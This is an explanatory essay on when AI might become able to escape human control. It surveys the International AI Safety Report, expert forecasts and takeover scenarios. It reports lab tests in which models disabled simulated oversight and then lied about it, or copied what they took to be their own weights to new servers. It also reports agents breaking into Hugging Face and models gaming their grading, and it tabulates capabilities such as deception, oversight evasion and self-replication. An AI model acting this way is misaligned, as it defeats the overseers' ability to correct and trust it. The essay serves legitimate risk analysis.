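# When AI might become capable of escaping human control: within years, within decades, or never

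## What loss of control would require, and what the International AI Safety Report says about when

In AI safety research, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only through extreme sacrifice or not at all. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that machines would one day take over from people. Within ten years the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Today the concern centres on general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks. Examples include large language models and the agents built on them, which plan and act with little supervision.

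The main reference point is the International AI Safety Report, which governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drew on 96 experts. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely within several years, and others saw a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The experts also disagreed about the timing of a group of emerging risks that included loss of control, with some thinking in terms of decades and others in terms of the next few years.

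### Active and passive loss of control

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control because they delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or because they trust the systems so much that nobody checks them. Competition encourages this, since a company or government that fears falling behind may delegate more than it would like. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

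Most research, and most of the debate about dates, concerns active loss of control. Passive loss requires no special abilities, because the AI does not have to defeat anyone. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes a version in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. A forecast of when AI will be able to overpower human safeguards does not predict when that might happen.

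### Three conditions for the active kind

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report named two factors in loss of control: whether AI systems will have the necessary capabilities, and whether they will use them. In the second edition (February 2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues added a third, the deployment environment. A severe loss of control would require all three.

For humans to lose control of an AI system, the system must have capabilities sufficient to undermine that control and a propensity to use them that way. A person could create that propensity by instructing the system to resist interference, out of malice or conviction. One founding figure of modern machine learning has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. The more common worry is misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment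 can arise because training rewards the wrong thing, or because the system learns the wrong thing from sound feedback. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

In some mathematical models, a capable system with the wrong goal tends to resist control, because an overseer who might interfere is an obstacle to almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Bengio cautions that some key models wrongly assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. The models give reason for concern, but they do not show that AI systems would probably resist control in practice.

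Loss of control requires a deployment that gives the AI the opportunity to escape it. Bengio and colleagues look at how critical the connected systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example), what access the AI has to the internet, cloud computing and other tools, and what it has permission to do, such as execute code or move money. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities, but an agent with access to a cloud platform might create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside system.

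Bengio, who also co-chairs a UN panel, thinks the three conditions have already occurred together once, in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition does not require the loss to be hard to reverse, and people did halt this incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They blame how a company ran the model more than the model itself.

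### The capabilities

The first edition lists ten control-undermining capabilities and the second lists seven. These are abilities that would let an AI system defeat human control if it used them. They fall into five groups based on what they would contribute.

| Group | Capabilities | What they would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained action | Agentic capabilities | Carrying a plan through many steps, tools and setbacks without human help |
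| Evading oversight | Deception; situational awareness; scheming (2025) or oversight evasion (2026) | Hiding actions, behaving well only under test, disabling monitors |
| Influence over people | Theory of mind; persuasion | Predicting what overseers believe and will do; talking people into granting access |
| Persistence | Autonomous replication and adaptation; offensive cyber capabilities (2025 only) | Surviving a shutdown through copies elsewhere; fending off attempts to regain control |
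| Growth | AI development; general research and development (both 2025 only) | Building stronger successors, or technologies that make up for a missing ability |

Bengio and colleagues call their shorter list non-exhaustive and still discuss cyber skills as a way for an AI to persist. The Singapore Consensus adds the ability to earn or seize money and computing power.

These groups of abilities matter mostly in combination. If a system can break into computers but cannot hide, people will probably respond quickly. One that hides well but cannot copy itself stops running once somebody notices it and switches it off. AI development is a special case because a system that can improve AI systems could acquire the other abilities in the process.

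### The conditional answer on timing

Bengio said in 2025 that if general-purpose AI advances extremely rapidly, it is "impossible to rule out" that systems will have sufficient capabilities to undermine human control within several years. He considered such capabilities unlikely in that period with slower progress.

Only the second half of this answer is a forecast. The first half leaves a possibility open, which someone who puts the chance at 5% could accept as easily as someone who puts it at 80%. The edition also found slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress all compatible with the evidence, so getting a date from it requires an assumption about the pace. The experts did agree that the systems of the time could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. After writing ended on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI shared early results for its o3 model. Bengio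 added a note that progress might stay fast or accelerate, and that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

A firmer answer would require knowing the level of ability at which loss of control becomes possible, and there is no agreed threshold. Experts do not know which combination of capabilities would be enough, and the capabilities may interact in ways they do not yet understand. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, because models now regularly detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

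The threshold for escaping control also rises as people improve their monitoring and other safeguards. Some AI progress helps with this, because one AI system can watch another. As a simplification, let C(t) be the capabilities of the best systems at time t, and R(t) the level required to defeat the safeguards then in force. AI becomes capable of escaping control at the first t where C(t) ≥ R(t). Extrapolating C alone gives the right date only if R stays constant. If R always stays above C, that date never comes. If companies give agents wider permissions, or cut back on safeguards under competitive pressure, R falls, and the date moves closer even without any progress in AI.

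### What the 2026 edition changed

The 2025 definition included the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The loss-of-control chapter of the second edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, although the executive summary keeps the older wording. The chapter also drops the conditional answer on timing. Bengio and colleagues write instead that it remains uncertain when the capabilities may reach dangerous levels.

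Researchers found that models were better at planning and more able to undermine oversight than a year earlier. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, experimenters presented files as a model's own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, and when they misbehaved, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

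The clearest negative finding was that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage was doubling about every seven months. The evidence predates December 2025, and agents now handle much longer tasks, so the finding may no longer hold. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. It also described assessing the risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

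### Three dates and one formula

People who argue about when AI will become dangerous often have different events in mind. One is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. When AI will surpass people is one of the field's biggest disagreements, according to an Associated Press article that Carrier Management carried in January 2025.

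AI could develop sufficient control-undermining capabilities before AGI, since hacking, concealment and self-copying do not require a system to be good at most jobs, or well after it, if safeguards hold. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that definitions of loss of control differ on how capable the AI must be. Some require AI more intelligent than humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". People who expect the same progress can therefore give different dates for when AI might escape human control.

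An AI takeover would be a further step, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people can no longer stop them. It cannot come before the capabilities, but it could follow them by decades or never happen. Stix and colleagues call the time in between a "state of vulnerability," when AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. A loss of control would not always end in takeover, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

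For active loss of control, the relation between the capabilities and the event fits in one line:

P(loss of control by year T) = P(capabilities by T) × P(loss of control by T, given capabilities by T)

The second factor covers propensity, deployment, and whether people manage to respond, none of which capabilities alone determine. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both see a 50% chance that sufficient capabilities will exist by 2030. One expects misalignment to be common and deployment careless, so puts the second factor at 40% and the overall risk at 20%. The other trusts the monitoring, so puts the second factor at 4% and the risk at 2%. Their risk estimates differ tenfold even though they agree about when the capabilities will arrive. A third forecaster, who sees only a 5% chance of the capabilities by 2030 but shares the first one's 40%, also arrives at a risk of 2%, though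 the second would disagree with both of those inputs.

The factors can be correlated. Very fast progress raises the first and probably also the second, because it leaves less time to build safeguards. The choice of T matters too, because if the capabilities appear a month before T, there is little time for anything to go wrong by then.

### Preparing without a date

Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start work on a serious problem depends on how long the solution will take, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until year forty-nine to start work on a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. On this reasoning, not knowing when AI might become capable of escaping human control does not justify delaying work on the problem.

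Bengio's 2025 edition partly supports this argument. If progress is extremely rapid and misaligned systems commonly appear well behaved at first, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time. But policymakers also have to weigh the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises. The asteroid is a poor comparison here because the astronomers in the story know that it is coming. Russell's argument seems strongest for work that takes a long time and would waste little if it proved unnecessary, such as developing better testing methods. It is weaker for measures like keeping AI out of critical infrastructure, which would forgo benefits for as long as they lasted.

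Governments have discussed loss of control without adopting a date for when it might become possible. The UK's October 2023 discussion papers on frontier AI treated it as a possible but disputed future risk. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, produced a 2025 statement in Shanghai that warned of systems operating "outside of anyone's control", as Stix and colleagues quote it. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi (2026), called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. Bengio warned the UN Security Council about loss of control that September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. US President Donald Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" that month, according to the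 Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, though he acknowledged, as Veiga reports, a need for some regulation. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

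## The case that the capabilities could arrive within a few years

Most people who expect AI to become capable of escaping human control within a few years rely on the same argument. They expect AI to take over the work of building better AI, which would speed up progress until AI systems exceed people at almost everything, including the skills needed to escape human control. They also expect that neither oversight nor training will be ready by then.

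### From automated research to loss of control

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and judging which experiments are worth running. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Once a system can do a researcher's whole job, a company can run as many copies of it as its computers allow.

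If AI systems that do AI research doubled the pace of progress, four years of advances would take two years. At ten times the pace, they would take less than five months. The pace would also rise along the way, because each better system would be a better researcher. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Progress keeps accelerating only if the systems improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise it gets a boost and then levels off.

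If the loop continues, it leads to superintelligence, and a company could develop all the capabilities that undermine human control without aiming for any of them.

Safeguards would have to improve as fast as capabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, warned in Toronto in November 2026 that current training rewards models for high scores and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton compared people overseeing a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the speed-up, but that would mean relying on them before anyone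 knows how to make them reliable.

The case depends most on the step from automated AI research to superiority at almost everything. An automated AI researcher can test many ideas inside a data centre and quickly see which ones raise a score, but other skills may require data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step, and that evidence of faster AI research does not bear on it.

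An AI might not need to match people at everything to escape control, though. A system that did all of a company's AI research would help train its own successors and would probably have access to the company's code and computers. It might be able to use that position to undermine control.

### Two earlier versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by extrapolating two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Aschenbrenner thought that if these trends continued, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Vast numbers of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At the existing rate, that would be a 100,000-fold gain in what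 the same computers can achieve. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow this down, but expected automated researchers to use what was available more efficiently.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a story about a fictional American company. AI takes over coding and then research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Staff find signs that the AI doing the research is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using that AI, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts it down and people stay in charge. Even in the race ending, the visible takeover comes years after the capabilities arrive.

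The scenario's title misled some readers. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive many years after 2027 but only a few years before it.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and several co-authors have revised their dates repeatedly at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs. They forecast three milestones, none of which is a date for escape from human control:

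- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task.

At first the forecast dates moved later. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 when the group published a new model on 31 December 2025. Three months later it was back to mid-2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that point Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, put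 the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

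These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry, their modelling may contain errors, and their analysis of what they had got wrong is "highly preliminary". Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred below 4%. Their earliest date for a superhuman AI researcher, a median of February 2027, comes from that same model, restricted to the runs that match the new estimate. It probably deserves less weight than their simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

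Others who take the argument seriously put the odds lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. The AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

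### Christiano's figures

Christiano's November 2026 forecasts cover takeover as well as capabilities. After a takeover, he says, anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The comparison comes from the Toronto lectures, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*. The figures in the lectures and those in the interview with Patel rest on different assumptions.

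| Estimate | Event | Period | Assumption about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 3 | Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow |
| Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None; allows for slowing |
| "Significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |
| About even | AI takeover | Three years | As fast as possible |

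Christiano's 10% includes futures in which companies or governments slow development, which the one third leaves out. So although the probability formula multiplies two chances, dividing 10% by one third to get 30% doesn't give his estimate of the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. The omitted futures matter because Christiano, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks slowing will probably be necessary.

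The error could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a significant slowdown, and that the one-year takeover risk is 2% with a slowdown and 18% without one. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%, as in Christiano's estimate. But the figure to divide by one third is 18%, not 10%, which gives 54%. This calculation also assumes that only a superintelligence could take over. If weaker systems could, the chance of sufficient capabilities within a year is higher than one third, and the chance of takeover given those capabilities is lower than 54%.

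On the same invented numbers, a full-speed risk of 18% in the first year leaves 32 percentage points of the 50% three-year risk for the second and third years. This fits Christiano's remark that "much of the risk is further out".

Christiano's earlier estimates were much lower. In a 2023 blog post he put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%, a figure the Longterm Wiki repeats. In an interview with Patel that October, he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would collect a star's energy. The 22% is not directly comparable with the coin flip, because it was not an estimate for development at full speed. Still, his expected dates have changed a lot. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano attributes the change partly to METR's findings and partly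 to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

These numbers are Christiano's personal judgments, which he hedges with "maybe" and "something like". The evidence he cites is mainly about how fast AI research and mathematics are progressing. It is weaker evidence of whether a very capable system would try to take over, and that question accounts for much of the gap between one in three and any estimate of the chance of takeover.

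### Amodei's narrower warning

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that obey whoever controls them. Amodei was describing a more capable version of the group of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

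This forecast puts the arrival of a limited capability between March and September 2027. A swarm that had taken over the internet's computers would have the hacking skill and persistence to resist removal. If getting the machines back proved extremely costly, the takeover would count as a loss of control under the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But governments would still exist, and people could still disconnect machines, at great expense. Amodei expected the possible damage to grow from there if AI became more powerful without guardrails, but he gave no date for an end to human rule.

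Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that, according to security experts, even this limited version, a botnet, might not be feasible. Amodei's broader expectations are less precise. In the earlier essay on policy, he wrote that another year or two of current trends would probably bring "powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" biological ones.

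### What other prominent figures have said

Other well-known figures usually give dates for AGI or superintelligence, and seldom for loss of control.

- **Geoffrey Hinton** said in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, as Field reports, without naming a year.
- **Yoshua Bengio** told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. His more recent claim about the July 2026 incident concerns a past event, not a future date.
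- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal in October 2025 of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down, but gave no date for any danger.
- **Demis Hassabis**, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had by April 2025 predicted AGI within about five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues note. Another co-founder, **Shane Legg**, said in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.
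- **Elon Musk** said in Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. When Musk backed Amodei's call in September, he cited a warning of his own from 2014 and named no year, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026).

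Altman's goal is the most relevant to the argument from automated research because it concerns the first step. But a company can miss its own target, and a target is weaker evidence than a forecast.

### Confident of the outcome, but not of the year

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They think training gives AI goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence pursuing such goals would defeat any human attempt to stop it.

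Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when AI will gain these capabilities. They think the outcome follows from general features of the situation, while the date depends on details such as who has which idea, how much companies spend and what governments forbid. Similarly, a person who drops an ice cube into hot water can be sure it will melt without being able to predict where any one molecule will go. Yudkowsky also argued in 2017 that even inventors misjudge their own field. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

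Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence close to 100% but leave open the chance of superintelligence by any particular year. Their position is consistent, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. It is a reason to act early, since they think no warning would reliably come in time.

### Do company leaders gain from these warnings?

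Several of the people who give short dates do not run AI companies. There is good reason to discount a chief executive's word, because AI companies can profit from talk of danger. It makes their products sound powerful to investors, and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky have no AI products to sell. Christiano is a less clear case because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although he speaks as a private citizen. Constantin reports that he wants AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and that he admits few share this view.

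Asking for a slowdown is also an odd way to promote a product, though some requests would require more sacrifice than others. Amodei's first step commits Anthropic to giving outside safety evaluators permanent access like that of employees but, as Franzen notes, not to slowing its own training. The reply is therefore stronger for Christiano than for Amodei.

### Have earlier short forecasts failed?

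Some forecasts of rapid AI progress have proved too early. In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and by January 2026 he had moved the date to 2026 or 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called that unlikely, though the deadline is still a few months away.

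However, forecasters who expected slower progress have been less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

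If Amodei is off by the same factor, his 6 to 12 months become 6 to 36, and the botnet could become possible between March 2027 and September 2029. But Todd scored predictions about AI progress in general, and nobody has a similar track record for predicting when AI could defeat its safeguards. The AI 2027 team's latest revision is another reason to be cautious about precise dates. In under three months, Kokotajlo went from giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to expecting one in 2027.

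## The case for decades, and the case for never

Large forecasting panels expect AI to progress much more slowly than Kokotajlo, Christiano or Amodei do. The panels typically expect AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work around 2050. People who answer "never" usually think that present methods lack something essential, that engineers can build capable systems that stay under control, or that intelligence by itself brings little power over the world.

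### Panels that expect decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The milestone they considered is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

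Without that assumption, the dates are later. The typical expert's overall chance by 2050 is only about 40% (half of 80%). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That happens in about 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% year (2050) and their 75% year (2065). The same calculation gives about a 20% chance that the milestone comes by 2039 and about a 20% chance that it does not come this century. These figures are rough, because group medians don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities would.

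A system that cost ten times as much as human staff would fail this test even if it could break into networks and hide there.

The panellists also answered before the July break-in at Hugging Face and the mathematical results of the autumn. One of their short-range forecasts nearly came true while the polling was still open. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier wave of the same panel, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A mathematician and an AI proved one of them, the Riemann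 hypothesis, in November 2026. Neither result refutes a forecast for 2050, but the panel would probably give earlier dates if it voted again today.

### Older surveys and a crowd forecast

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of people who publish in machine learning. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2060, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. But the 2023 forecast for when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116. Because the date shifts by 69 years with the wording, these forecasts are a weak guide to timing.

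The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That question had no time frame, so the answer isn't evidence about when this might happen.

Such expert surveys have sometimes been accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an early one on 32 specific milestones and judged the experts' timing "just right" overall. But Todd found that experts underestimated the pace of progress in the 18 months to October 2026.

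Debate has done little to reduce disagreement among forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters exchanged views in stages over four months, under a design meant to reward persuasive reasons as well as accuracy, as Hadshar and the organisers describe. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that a later months-long collaboration between opposing experts also produced little convergence. They used language models to break down what guests on a long-running technology podcast had said about AI risk. On extinction, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and about a ninth concerned values. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts,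 but if this pattern holds more widely, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute.

Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter a prediction, gives much earlier dates than the panels. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has drawn well over a thousand forecasters. To qualify, a single system must hold up in a long conversation with expert judges, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car with a robot. The median forecast has moved both earlier and later over time.

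| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | February 2025 | First general AI system | April 2030 |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | Same | June 2033 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if this century |
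| Superforecasters, same panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if this century |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |

In the same month, the Metaculus forecast for a weaker milestone, which doesn't require a robot, was September 2027. Much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 probably comes from the definitions, since passing a fixed set of tests is easier than beating professionals in every office job. Neither milestone measures the ability to defeat safeguards, and the model car task is almost irrelevant to that ability.

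The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In the institute's 2026 poll, the public's median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public was also less optimistic about the outcome, with about 42% expecting AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

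### Why progress might take decades

Survey medians come without a shared argument, but researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in computing power and AI, have made some of the more detailed arguments for a timeline of decades. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do all remote work until around 2045. He doubted that automated researchers alone could speed up progress very much, because copying them would not provide the extra computing power needed for their experiments. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Human perception and movement are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while algebra is too recent for evolution to have done much to shape our ability at it. AI's success at mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how close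 it is to the ordinary competence that people take for granted.

The argument about computing power matters for loss of control because it challenges the feedback loop that short timelines depend on, but the argument has become harder to hold with confidence. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. However, METR would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and even a doubling could level off. Erdil himself gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is high for someone known for long timelines.

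### Do present methods lack something essential?

Bengio and colleagues note that sceptics who consider catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. The best-known critic of present methods is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and left Meta to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

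LeCun starts by comparing the data that children and language models learn from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, on the order of all the text that the largest language models learn from. The child also sees what happens when things fall, break or get pushed, which text mostly leaves out. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, but said that most of the real world is far less predictable (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, relaying the Korea Herald). He wants "world models", systems that learn physical laws and causes and can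 predict what an action will do.

LeCun held to this view after the Riemann proof. In an interview covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His "never" applies only to that method, and leading models already learn from images and from trial and error in software as well as from text. LeCun is also trying to build what he says they lack, which would remove this objection if he succeeds.

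The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single scale, where progress on the first must lead to the second. She argues that human intelligence depends on common sense and on having a body, and that researchers keep underestimating both. At the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell and LeCun won over a few per cent of the audience, but most still agreed with the motion that it does. *Why They Disagree* suggests how common their view is, since it found ten different podcast guests claiming that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence.

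Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Claude had no existing proof to copy, so the result counts heavily against the claim that language models can only rearrange what they have read.

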